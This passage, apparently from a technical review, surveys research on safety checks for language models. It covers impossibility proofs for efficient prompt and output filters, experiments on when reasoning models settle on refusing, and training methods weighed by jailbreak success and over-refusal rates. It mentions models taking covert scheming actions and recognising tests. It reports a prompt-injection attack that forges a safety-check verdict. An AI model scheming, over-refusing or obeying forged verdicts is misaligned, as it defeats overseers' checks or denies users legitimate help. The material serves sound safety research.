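Amer and colleagues ask whether a correct check exists, regardless of how long it takes. Services also need checks that are fast and cheap to run. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that efficient filters do not always exist if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

Their main result is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that no prompt filter much faster than the model can tell from the innocent ones. The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to set but take a fixed amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

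Three further results allow more powerful filters. They cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, which is the usual formal definition of an efficient program.

| What the filter checks | Filters covered | The model in the result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Much faster than the model | Responds to harmful prompts that look innocent | Time-lock puzzles exist |
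| Prompts | Any polynomial-time filter | Shares a secret key with the attacker | One-way functions exist |
| Prompts | Any polynomial-time filter | Has a public key that the attacker uses | Public-key encryption exists |
| Outputs | Any polynomial-time filter, including ones that run longer than the model | Produces harmful outputs that look harmless | Time-lock puzzles exist |

One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography assumes that such functions exist, although nobody has proved it. The original time-lock puzzle would not withstand a quantum computer, but researchers have since built others on mathematical problems that might.

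Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that judgment has to be part of the model itself. This goes further than their theorems, which show that some models defeat every efficient filter, but not that the models people use are among them. They acknowledge that the model in their main result may behave in a contrived way, and two of the other results require a model that cooperates with the attacker. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography that once looked artificial have later led to real attacks.

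The assumption that the filter is weaker than the model is realistic for many services. Ball and colleagues argue that a filter as capable as the model could simply replace it, and would raise the question of who checks the filter. Their results show that outside filters can fail. They do not cover probes or the model's own refusals, so they don't establish that checks inside the model succeed.

The result on outputs is the hardest to apply. It uses a measure of harm constructed so that no efficient filter can recognise the harmful outputs. This measure suits harm that becomes apparent only when someone acts on the output, as in Ball and colleagues' example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain clients. It suits weapon instructions less well, because the reader must be able to understand them, so a filter with similar abilities could too,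 unless the reader had a private way of decoding the text.

### Vague policies and tolerated errors

No deployed model exactly matches the conditions of Theorem 1. Services limit the length of answers, so the number of possible outputs is finite and an exact guard exists in principle, such as a table with a verdict for every output. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens, that table would need about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ entries. A more compact guard might exist for a particular policy, and Amer and colleagues do not rule this out. They prove only that, for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can produce the right guard for every length limit.

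Theorem 1 also does not determine how often a guard errs in ordinary use, because infinitely many mistakes can fall on outputs that almost never occur. For any policy and any fixed pattern of use, some sound guard blocks permitted outputs as rarely as one likes. It passes the permitted outputs in a large enough finite set of common outputs and blocks everything else. Finding that guard may be impractical, but a low measured error rate is still compatible with the theorem.

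An average can still mislead when people are trying to cause errors. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss per use. If an attacker accounts for a share *α* of uses and gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability *σ*, and each such output causes a loss of at least *λ*, the bound is *ασλ*. Suppose one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds one time in ten. The expected loss is then at least *λ*/10,000 per use, even if the guard hardly ever errs with ordinary users. This may be acceptable if the harm is minor and unacceptable if it is catastrophic.

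Real policies are also vaguer than the sets in these theorems. A rule against "dangerous medical advice" doesn't determine a verdict for every answer, and careful reviewers may disagree about borderline ones. Until someone settles those cases, an exact guard has no correct verdict to match. How they are settled can also affect whether an exact guard is possible, since a list of banned phrases is decidable but a ban on whatever would cause harm may not be. But a precise rule may not fully capture the concern behind it, so a guard that enforces the rule perfectly may still let harm through or block useful warnings.

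Amer and colleagues prove that, for a full generator and a policy that forbids infinitely many outputs, no single algorithm can take any guard's code and determine whether the guard is sound. People can still prove that particular guards are sound, and this is easier when the guard is simple. This supports Anderson's verifiability criterion, but it is a problem for output classifiers. They are usually large neural networks, so their operators have to rely on measured error rates instead of the proof Anderson wanted.

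Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that a policy defined by meaning or effect state a tolerated error rate, the pattern of use it applies to, and the kind of attacker it assumes. They also want anyone offering an assurance to separate proven claims from measured ones, and to say who can respond when an assumption turns out to be wrong.

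## Experiments on when a reasoning model decides to refuse

A check at the end of prefill can predict the answer only to the extent that the prompt already determines it. A chat model that answers at once has to refuse or comply from its first words. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before answering, and several research groups have tried to find where in that text the outcome becomes fixed. Some sample the model many times from the same point and count the refusals, while others train probes on its activations. Their results look contradictory. Depending on the study, the outcome seems to be fixed before the reasoning starts, in its first sentences, or in its last few tokens.

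### Sampling many answers from the same trace

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, separated the prompt's influence on refusal from the trace's. They collected 1,946 prompts from five public test sets, some clearly harmful and some borderline, and added 500 more borderline ones for this test because some of the models refused so often. Each model wrote five traces per prompt and then five answers per trace, for up to 25 answers per prompt. If the prompt alone determined whether a model refused, the choice of trace would make no difference.

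A language model that could not read the traces scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance:

score = (1 − *refusal*) × (*specificity* + *convincingness*) / 2

Here *refusal* is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it did not, and the other two are ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared the standard deviation across all the answers to a prompt with the standard deviation across the answers that followed a single trace. Suppose a prompt has two traces, and the model always refuses after one and always complies after the other. The standard deviation is 0.5 for the prompt and 0 for each trace, so the choice of trace explains all the variation in refusal.

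| Model | Average score | Standard deviation, prompt fixed | Standard deviation, prompt and trace fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Three of these models are distilled, meaning their developers trained them to imitate a larger model. GPT-OSS-20B is the smaller of OpenAI's two downloadable models, and OpenAI trained it to reason about safety policies in its trace. It refused most requests, so its outcomes varied little even before the trace was fixed and hardly at all afterward.

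Part of the fall in each row occurs because five answers usually have a smaller standard deviation than 25 answers from the same source. For a prompt that the model refuses half the time at random, the expected values are about 0.43 and 0.49, and the relative difference is larger when one outcome is rare. The averages therefore somewhat exaggerate the influence of the trace. The results for individual prompts are stronger evidence of that influence. On one request, the distilled Llama model refused all ten times after each of three traces and complied fully all ten times after each of the other two. If the model still chose at random after each trace, it would almost never produce this pattern.

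A small standard deviation does not prove that the model had decided before it started reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that a model could work out its decision afresh in every trace and always reach the same result.

To find where in the trace the outcome was determined, they cut traces after each sentence and had the model write the rest of the trace and the answer ten times from each cut. For each of two models, they randomly chose 32 prompts where the trace clearly affected the outcome, defined as a standard deviation of at least 0.43 for the prompt and at most 0.03 on average for a fixed trace. In the distilled Llama model, variation in the outcome dropped sharply within the first few sentences, often after the first. In GPT-OSS-20B, it declined gradually over the whole trace.

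The distilled model's early choice doesn't look much like deliberation. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran it 15 times from each of several opening sentences. For one request, openings with almost the same meaning led to average scores as far apart as 0.00 and 0.98. The other DeepSeek model responded to the same openings in a broadly similar way. Both models learned from DeepSeek-R1, so they may have picked up the same associations between certain openings and certain endings. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitation can teach a model the form of deliberation without its full function. They add that GPT-OSS-20B is also more than twice the size of the distilled Llama model, so they can't tell whether training or size made the difference.

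On the selected prompts, a check at the end of prefill can't detect whether the model will refuse, because that isn't settled yet. Moving the check a few sentences later would help with the distilled model, but not with GPT-OSS-20B, where the outcome isn't settled that early.

### Predicting the outcome before the reasoning

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, reached a conclusion that sounds quite different. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning on 2,500 harmful prompts and 6,750 harmless ones that models tend to refuse by mistake. Each model answered each prompt once. Four safety classifiers judged the answers, and an answer counted as a refusal if at least three labeled it one.

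They then trained a probe to predict this verdict from the model's activations at the first token of the trace. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a higher refusal score to a randomly chosen case that ended in refusal than to one that ended in compliance. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect probe would score 1. The probe reached 0.84 to 0.95, depending on the model. A second probe, which had only the text of that first token, did little better than guessing, scoring between 0.50 and 0.60 with harmful and harmless prompts pooled.

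Ri and colleagues also placed probes at 20 points along the prompt. The signal stayed weak for most of the prompt and rose steeply near the end of prefill, so a probe placed there can detect it.

It is less clear what information the probe uses. The text comparison rules out the explanation that the first word of the trace reveals the outcome, but the prompt's wording still might, because the comparison did not include the prompt. A probe can also predict the outcome without detecting a decision the model has already made. Suppose a model always refuses 400 of 1,000 prompts, always answers another 400, and refuses each of the remaining 200 at random half the time. A probe that scored prompts only by their refusal rates would have an AUROC of 0.98, but it could not predict better than chance whether the model would refuse any of those 200 prompts on a given run.

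Whether a model refuses can therefore be highly predictable before the reasoning begins, even if the outcome depends on the trace for a sizeable minority of prompts. The probe's error rate also matters for anyone who wants to use it as a check. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliances, was between 76 and 88 percent, so even for the best model it was wrong about one time in eight.

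### How much changes after the opening

Ri and colleagues then tested whether the rest of the trace matters. For each prompt they sampled eight traces, cut each one at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of its length, and sampled eight final answers from every cut. If *q* is the share of refusals among the eight answers, the variance for that cut is:

4*q*(1 − *q*)

They averaged this over the traces and called it the continuation variance. The factor of 4 makes the maximum 1, which occurs when four answers are refusals and four are not. If all eight are refusals or none are, the value is 0. With seven refusals in eight, *q* is 7/8 and the value is 4 × 7/8 × 1/8, or about 0.44, so one differing answer raises the value nearly halfway to its maximum.

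Sets of eight fair coin tosses would average 0.875 rather than 1, because they often split unevenly. The models' average was already under 0.2 at 20 percent of the trace, and it fell further after that. Since the smallest value above zero is 0.44, more than half of the sets of eight must have been unanimous. Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after about the first fifth of the trace.

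The average could hide exceptions, though. If a fifth of the prompts still had even odds of refusal at that point and the rest were settled, the average would be 0.175.

Low variance at each cut also does not show that the cuts agree with one another. If a model always refused when its trace was cut at 20 percent and always complied when it was cut at 80 percent, the continuation variance would be zero at both points even though the outcome had reversed. For questions with a correct answer, *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) separates the probability that a model would be right if it stopped now from the probability that it will be right once it finishes. It shows that a steady forecast of the final result is no evidence that further reasoning does no harm. For refusals, the corresponding distinction is between what the model would answer now and what it will answer at the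 end. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured the final answer by having the model write the rest of the trace, while Ri and colleagues measured the current answer by sampling answers from the shortened trace.

Ri and colleagues provide better evidence for their conclusion by analyzing individual sentences. They took 500 prompts, sampled four traces for each, and had three frontier models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Between 15 and 34 percent of the traces, depending on the model, switched sides at least once. For each switch, they sampled 100 answers from the trace just before it and 100 from the trace just after. About three quarters of the switches happened when at least 95 percent of the answers already agreed, and 71 to 92 percent made no statistically significant difference to the answers. When a switch did make a significant difference,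 the answers nearly always moved in the direction of the new text.

So a passage in which the model seems to reconsider usually doesn't change the outcome. Reasoning as a whole sometimes does. Ri and colleagues compared each model with and without reasoning, using 32 answers per prompt in each condition, and the majority outcome changed for 3 to 30 percent of prompts. But reasoning did not make the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both kinds, and the other three tended to comply with more of both. The safety interventions that Ri and colleagues tested mostly produced the same kind of trade-off.

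### A refusal signal that drops at the end

*Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) reported that some reasoning models head towards refusal for most of the trace and then comply, which is unexpected if the opening of the trace usually settles the matter. Yin, Leong and colleagues trained a probe to estimate how likely a model is to refuse and applied it at every token, from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In models with poor safety records, the score for harmful requests rose gradually and then stayed high for most of the trace, at a level comparable to that of well-aligned models. It then fell abruptly at the last few tokens, the fixed sequence that closes the reasoning.

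Models that did well on safety tests, including Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop, and in some the score rose at the end, so the drop isn't common to all reasoning models.

Further results suggest that the drop affects behaviour. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and made the model answer, the drop shrank and the model refused more often. They also traced the drop to a small share of the attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Switching those heads off made the models refuse far more often. Fine-tuning two models on just the 700 training examples with the largest drops reduced harmful compliance on one benchmark from 32 to 5 percent in one model and from 31 to 3 percent in the other.

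The high score before the drop is harder to interpret. Yin and colleagues trained the probe only on the last token of the reasoning, so its scores there are more reliable than those in the middle of a trace. Their refusal examples were harmful requests that the model had declined, and their compliance examples were ordinary, harmless chats. The training data included no harmful requests that the model had complied with. A probe can do well on such data by detecting a harmful topic rather than an intention to refuse.

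Probes can also learn a prompt's phrasing rather than whether it is harmful. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in seven chat models. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on prompts from the datasets used in training, but never exceeded 44 percent on two unfamiliar sets of harmful prompts. Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of prompts with harmless content and kept the grammar. The probes still flagged most of these harmless prompts, but far fewer after a model reworded them, so they had largely learned the phrasing of the test sets. Yin and colleagues' probe did generalise to a second set of harmful prompts, so it may be less fragile, but that test doesn't show whether the probe detects the model's recognition of harm or its intention to refuse.

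### Recognising danger without refusing

A small study of medical requests suggests that these two things can diverge. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B 20 plainly unsafe requests, such as fabricating trial data or withholding information from patients, and 20 harmless clinical questions. They used a verbalizer, a model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language, rather than a probe that returns a number. A judge model then labelled the description at each token as neutral, concerned about safety, or explicitly refusing.

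Gemma refused 14 of the unsafe requests and complied with six. While it was still processing the request, concern appeared in the descriptions for 11 of the 14 requests it went on to refuse, all six it complied with, and none of the harmless requests. Concern therefore indicated that a request was sensitive but did not predict whether Gemma would refuse. Explicit refusal appeared at this stage for only five of the 14. Once Gemma began to answer, refusal appeared for all 14 and for none of the six.

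Hauke and colleagues infer that the commitment to refuse forms during generation, but the evidence for that timing is weak. In five cases the language of refusal appeared earlier, and with only six instances of compliance, the study had little chance of detecting an early difference between the groups. Hauke and colleagues also acknowledge that a verbalizer may describe its own knowledge instead of what it reads from the other model. Gemma-3-27B isn't a reasoning model, so the study has no trace to examine. The study shows more convincingly that a model can register a request as unsafe and still comply. If the same is true of the models that Yin and colleagues studied, their high scores during the reasoning may reflect recognition of danger, and the drop may mark the point where it becomes clear that recognition will not lead to refusal.

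### Why the findings seem to conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of prompts. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked inside the trace only for prompts where different traces had led to different outcomes. Ri and colleagues averaged over all their prompts, including many that a model would nearly always refuse or nearly always answer. A model can be predictable across a full set of prompts but unpredictable on those where its outcomes vary, so both results can be true of GPT-OSS-20B, which appears in both studies.

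The measurements differ as well. Sampling answers shows what the model does from a given point, including how often, but says nothing about the mechanism. A probe shows that activations contain information related to the outcome, but not that the model uses it. Ri and colleagues also measured how far apart the activations of refusing and complying traces were at each point:

*J* = (distance between the two groups' averages)² / (variation within the groups)

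Ri and colleagues found that the distance between the two groups was high at the start of the trace, low in the middle and high again at the end. Yin and colleagues found what looks like the reverse, but both results could hold because they plotted the refusal score for harmful requests instead. If some traces lose the refusal signal at the end and others keep it, the average score falls while the distance between the groups grows.

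Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, place the decisive moment elsewhere, at the first generated token. They compared three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary chat models from the same families. For each pair, they identified activation directions linked to refusal in the chat model and measured how strongly both models' activations pointed in those directions. On 100 harmful prompts, the refusal signal in the reasoning models partly tracked that in the chat models during prompt processing, then dropped at the first generated token. The gap between the models widened there by 189, 20 and 100 percent of the signal's average strength.

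Ri and colleagues could predict the outcome from activations at the same token, so the information is still present there. One possible explanation is that the first token plays a different role in the two kinds of model. In a chat model it may already be the start of an apology, while the distilled models nearly always begin with a word like "Okay", as Yang and colleagues note, even when they go on to refuse. If so, a weak signal along a direction taken from the chat model may mean only that no apology is coming yet. Intervening at that token did reduce harmful compliance, however, so the opening does influence the outcome.

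Differences between models explain only some of the conflict. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B appears in all four studies of reasoning models, though in Ri and colleagues' study it is one of the additional cases. In that model, the outcome on selected prompts settles in the first sentences, the two groups of traces are far apart at the beginning and the end, and one refusal signal drops at the first token while another drops at the last. These results describe different quantities, all covered by the word "decision".

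Other kinds of decisions also have no standard place in the trace. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could often predict from activations, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. Altering those activations reversed the choice in 7 to 79 percent of cases, and the trace then often justified the new choice. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that on a range of reasoning tasks the answer usually becomes fixed at a single step, well before the trace ends. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which concerns models that may choose not to act, a probe did no better than a text-only baseline through the first three quarters of the reasoning, with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.68, but reached 0.976 at the end. The paper warns that a probe at the end may be picking up what the model has just written,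 so its success there doesn't prove that the decision formed late.

All the evidence on refusal comes from open models far smaller than frontier models. Most of those in the three main studies have between 7 and 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, while DeepSeek-R1, which several of them were distilled from, has 671 billion. Ri and colleagues found the same high-low-high pattern in a model with 32 billion, which is some evidence that the pattern doesn't disappear as models get larger. But companies train their frontier models more extensively for safety, and the contrast between GPT-OSS-20B and the distilled models suggests that training may change where in the trace the outcome settles. A figure such as "the first 20 percent" would therefore need to be measured in a frontier model before being applied to it.

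### Whether an early decision leaves a gap

For most prompts in these experiments, the model leans strongly toward refusing or complying by the time it starts to reason, and it rarely changes course. An early decision that persists leaves little room for a TOCTOU gap, because nothing relevant changes between the decision and the answer. However, nothing checks the decision again. The doubts and reconsiderations in the trace may look like a second review of the request, but if most of them have no effect, the reasoning adds little protection beyond the initial judgement, and a model that misjudges a request at the outset will probably act on the mistake.

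An early refusal decision, unlike the remembered results that worried Saltzer and Schroeder, does not go out of date, because the request stays the same. But the decision may have been wrong from the start, and rechecking the same evidence with the same model is unlikely to reveal the error. A check would need different evidence, such as the answer itself, or a different judge.

A gap between the check and the answer does open when the reasoning trace determines whether the model refuses. Suppose a model refuses a certain request seven times in eight, and a service skips its later checks whenever a probe at the end of prefill predicts refusal. Refusal is the best prediction the probe can make, but one answer in eight is still harmful. The service makes the same mistake as in the file cases by assuming that an earlier result still holds, although here nobody has to tamper with anything in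 between.

The drop that Yin and colleagues found comes closest to the classic failure, in which something changes between check and use. A monitor that read the activations halfway through the trace would find a strong refusal signal, a reasonable basis for predicting a refusal, but the signal would be gone by the time the answer began. Whether the case truly fits depends on what the signal represented. If it represented a decision to refuse, something overturned that decision at the last moment, and the case fits well. If it represented only recognition of harm, as the medical study makes plausible, there was no decision to overturn, and the model recognized the harm without that recognition leading it to refuse. The second reading seems somewhat more likely, given how Yin and colleagues trained their probe, but no published experiment settles it.

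Both readings lead to much the same advice about where to place checks. A sign that the model has recognised danger should not count as evidence that it will refuse, but a separate program could still use it. Hauke and colleagues suggest that a monitor might detect this sign during prefill and raise a warning before the model produces any harmful answer, though they expect that relying on the sign alone would also flag legitimate but sensitive medical questions.

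The model's own refusal does not meet Anderson's three criteria, wherever in the trace it forms. It is not tamper-proof, because the text being judged also influences the judgment. It isn't a separate step, so an operator can't confirm that it has run on every request. It also depends on billions of parameters that nobody can verify. An early refusal is still valuable, because it can prevent the model from writing the harmful text at all. But refusal is part of the behaviour that a reference monitor would have to check, and when it fails, only a later check can stop the answer.

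## Experiments that move the safety decision earlier or later

Training can change when a model decides whether to refuse. Some researchers have trained models to decide before they start reasoning. Others have trained them to reason about a written policy, or to draft an answer and judge the draft.

### Reasoning about a written policy

Using the trace for a safety check goes back to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which teaches a model the text of human-written safety specifications and trains it to reason about them before answering. OpenAI used this method for its o-series reasoning models, which identify the relevant policy passages in the trace and draft a response to fit them.

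*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes how deliberative alignment training works. A strong reasoning model receives a request together with the policy that applies to it, and writes a trace and an answer. The developers filter out poor examples, remove the policy from the prompts, and train the model on the remaining requests, traces and answers, so it has to learn to recall the policy. Reinforcement learning often follows.

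*RAPO* (2026) suggests that judgements in a safety trace can affect the answer because they become part of the text the model continues from, much like worked examples in a prompt. A typical safety trace names something in the request and then calls it harmful or harmless.

The method doesn't fully replace a model's earlier behaviour. Pathmanathan and Huang used it to train six small chat models on traces from larger reasoning models, and a safer teacher did not always produce a safer student. They also sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt, and many prompts that drew an unsafe response on a single try drew a safe one more than half the time. Refusal therefore still depended partly on chance, even after a model had learned to reason about safety.

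The student's activations on unsafe responses were also closer to those of the original chat model. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore kept whichever of the eight responses had activations that differed most from the original model's. This reduced attack success by an average of 28 to 35 percent, depending on the benchmark, with some loss of accuracy on ordinary tasks. The selection is a further check that runs only after the student has generated all eight responses.

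OpenAI's larger models may retain less of their old behaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that training with a specification against scheming cut the rate of covert actions from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini, though rare but serious failures remained. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), an account of the same project, adds that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so part of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

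### Deciding before the trace

In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning switched on and off. They then trained them with their own method, PreSafe. The table gives attack success rates on two sets of harmful prompts and scores on two mathematics tests, all in percent.

| Model | Condition | StrongREJECT attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
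|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Reasoning on | 70.9 | 79.6 | 50.0 | 89.8 |
| 7B | Reasoning off | 3.1 | 24.8 | 19.3 | 77.7 |
| 7B | PreSafe, reasoning on | 3.4 | 24.4 | 46.0 | 90.7 |
| 8B | Reasoning on | 32.3 | 71.1 | 40.0 | 87.4 |
| 8B | Reasoning off | 3.6 | 27.0 | 14.0 | 70.2 |
| 8B | PreSafe, reasoning on | 0.0 | 20.8 | 47.3 | 87.6 |
| 14B | Reasoning on | 53.7 | 66.8 | 56.7 | 91.8 |
| 14B | Reasoning off | 0.5 | 14.5 | 21.1 | 76.2 |
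| 14B | PreSafe, reasoning on | 0.1 | 1.8 | 49.3 | 91.2 |

Without reasoning, the models refused far more harmful requests but did much worse at mathematics. Chen and colleagues concluded that the models could already make sound safety decisions and that reasoning interfered with them. Yin and colleagues found that cutting the reasoning short increased refusals, which is consistent with this conclusion. However, GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more when it reasoned.

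PreSafe tries to keep the decisions of the non-reasoning model and the abilities of the reasoning one. Chen and colleagues first record which requests a safe model refuses, and train a small text classifier to predict its decisions. The safe model can be the same model with reasoning switched off, as it was for the results in the table. The classifier then gives each training request a probability of refusal. A temporary layer has to predict that probability from the reasoning model's activations on the prompt, before any trace exists. The training minimises:

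*L* = *L*_task + *λL*_align

*L*_align is the error in that prediction. *L*_task is the error in ordinary training, where the model learns to refuse harmful requests immediately and to answer harmless ones after reasoning. The weight *λ* was 0.5. Reducing *L*_align changes the model as well as the temporary layer, so the model's activations on the prompt carry more information about whether to refuse. Chen and colleagues discarded the layer and the classifier after training.

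In the main test, on six models, attack success fell from 26–67 percent to 3–7 percent on StrongREJECT, and from 51–64 percent to 14–25 percent on WildJailbreak. The models largely kept their mathematical ability, with MATH-500 scores staying within a point of the originals. AIME scores changed more, but that test has only 30 problems, so the changes amount to one or two problems.

When Chen and colleagues trained the 7B model without *L*_align, attack success on StrongREJECT was 11.2 percent, compared with 5.4 for the full method and 66.0 for the original model. On WildJailbreak it was 53.6 percent, compared with 18.8 and 64.4. Training the model to refuse immediately was therefore enough to stop most of the requests in StrongREJECT, which are fairly direct, while the extra training of the activations mattered most for the disguised requests in WildJailbreak.

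PreSafe removes the reasoning between decision and answer only for refusals. When the model refuses immediately, there is no reasoning trace in which the decision could change. If it misclassifies a harmful request as harmless, it writes a full trace and answer, and PreSafe hasn't trained it to reassess the request. The decision also remains partly random, since attack success rose when Chen and colleagues made the sampling more random, most sharply on WildJailbreak.

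### Judging a draft

In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) put the check later because a request can disguise its purpose, but an attempt to answer it often reveals that purpose. In their method, Answer-Then-Check, the model summarises the answer it would give in one to five sentences, judges the summary against safety policies, and then answers or refuses. The user receives only the final answer or refusal.

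Cao and colleagues built a dataset of 80,426 examples, of which 35,175 contain harmful requests and 45,251 harmless ones. Nearly two thirds of each group imitate the style of known attacks, so a model trained on the data can't do well by refusing everything written in that style. Most models refuse to write harmful answers, so they had a model without safety training write them and another model summarise them. A third model, given the relevant policy, explained why each summary did or did not break it. Training on just 500 examples raised the average safety score from 0.49 to 0.89, and training on the full set raised it to 0.94.

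Cao and colleagues trained two ordinary chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first on the dataset and then, in a separate version, with reinforcement learning. In the table, the attack success rate is an average over plain harmful requests and seven kinds of attack. The last three columns give over-refusal rates on different sets of harmless requests, and the requests in WJ-Eval imitate attacks. All figures are percentages.

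| Model | Version | Attack success | XSTest | OKTest | WJ-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Original | 49.9 | 6.4 | 15.0 | 0.8 |
| Llama | Trained on the dataset | 9.5 | 2.8 | 11.3 | 0.8 |
| Llama | Reinforcement learning | 0.7 | 0.8 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Qwen | Original | 68.7 | 5.6 | 15.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen | Trained on the dataset | 10.5 | 3.6 | 11.3 | 1.6 |
| Qwen | Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 11.2 |

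Llama Guard, the classifier that judged these attacks, also supplied the reward in reinforcement learning, so its judgments could be biased in favor of the version trained that way. But a second classifier, not used in training, found attack success rates of only 0.4 and 0.7 percent for that version.

Cao and colleagues tested whether the draft itself helps by building their own version of deliberative alignment from the same requests, with a check that reads the request instead of a draft. Two kinds of attack succeeded against it 10.0 percent of the time on average, compared with 6.7 percent for Answer-Then-Check. The over-refusal rates were almost equal. The same attacks succeeded against the original Llama model half the time. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training the model to reason about safety at all, with a smaller contribution from the draft.

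Answer-Then-Check also leaves a gap. Write *d* for the draft and *c* for the model's check of it. The model then samples:

*d* ~ *p*(*d* | *x*), then *c* ~ *p*(*c* | *x*, *d*), then *a* ~ *p*(*a* | *x*, *d*, *c*)

The check judges the draft *d* rather than the answer *a* that the user receives. A draft is better evidence about the answer than the prompt alone because it describes the planned answer, but a short summary can omit the details that make an answer dangerous. Cao and colleagues had the model check a summary instead of a complete answer to save computation.

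The check also misses some harmful drafts. Across plain requests and three kinds of attack, the model wrote a harmful draft and judged it safe for 2.4 percent of prompts on average, and for 8.0 percent under the most effective attack. The share of harmful drafts that the check missed must be higher than these figures, because many of the other drafts were harmless.

Reinforcement learning rewarded harmless drafts as well as harmless answers, and the average safety score of the drafts rose from 0.79 to 0.995. A service can therefore show the drafts to users, but this change undermines the original reason for writing them. A model that writes a harmless draft for a disguised harmful request must already be avoiding the harm, so part of the safety decision now happens before the draft. The low attack success rate of this version is therefore only weak evidence that checking a draft helps.

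### Safety gained through more refusals

Ri and colleagues tested nine other interventions on four reasoning models. Three add text to the trace without retraining the model. SafePath starts the trace with a sentence about safety, PSR regularly inserts a question about whether the text so far is harmful, and SafeRemind inserts a reminder when the model seems about to commit to a decision. The other six retrain the model, mostly on examples of safety reasoning.

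None of the 36 combinations of model and intervention lowered both the attack success rate and the over-refusal rate. On Phi-4-Reasoning, the three interventions that add text cut attack success by 14 to 15 percentage points but raised over-refusal by 32 to 33. Their results were almost identical, although they intervene at different places in the trace. All three were meant to encourage reconsideration, but they made the model switch fewer times between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance.

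Retraining had larger and less predictable effects. RAPO, discussed above, reduced attack success on Olmo-3-7B-Think from 70.6 to 17.7 percent but raised over-refusal from 21.2 to 49.9 percent, a tradeoff some services might accept. STAR-1, which trains on 1,000 examples of safety reasoning, lowered over-refusal on GPT-OSS-20B from 44.9 to 14.8 percent but raised attack success from 26.5 to 71.7 percent. The training seems to have undone some of the model's existing safeguards.

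Ri and colleagues did not test PreSafe or Answer-Then-Check, and the published results for these two look better. PreSafe lowered attack success on all six models. On 500 ordinary harmless requests, it raised over-refusal for four of the models, including from 4.0 to 11.4 percent for the 7B model, and lowered it for the other two. Training on the Answer-Then-Check dataset lowered attack success. It also lowered over-refusal on XSTest and OKTest but changed it little on WJ-Eval.

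These over-refusal tests are easier than those Ri and colleagues used, which consist largely of harmless requests designed to look dangerous. GPT-OSS-20B refused 7.9 percent of the requests in XSTest but 58.1 percent of those in OR-Bench, one of the harder sets. Answer-Then-Check might also do worse on such requests, since reinforcement learning raised Qwen's over-refusal on WJ-Eval from 0.8 to 11.2 percent.

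Attack success rates from different papers are hard to compare too. Before any intervention, Qwen3-8B complied with 51 percent of WildJailbreak prompts in Chen and colleagues' test and 86 percent in Ri and colleagues' test. The two tests used different prompts and judges. Both methods partly avoid the trade-off in their own papers' results, but nobody has shown that they would do so on the harder tests.

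### When the model checks itself

These methods all have the model check itself, so none separates the checking mechanism from what it checks. But they fall short of the three criteria in somewhat different ways.

The main problem under the tamper-proof criterion is that the user's text and the model's check are in the same stream of text. When Cao and colleagues added a forged verdict from the safety check to their prompts, average attack success against the Llama model rose from 3.7 to 7.4 percent, and success for the most effective attack rose from 10 to 22 percent. They suggest rejecting requests that contain the check's markers, a simple rule that doesn't rely on the model's judgement.

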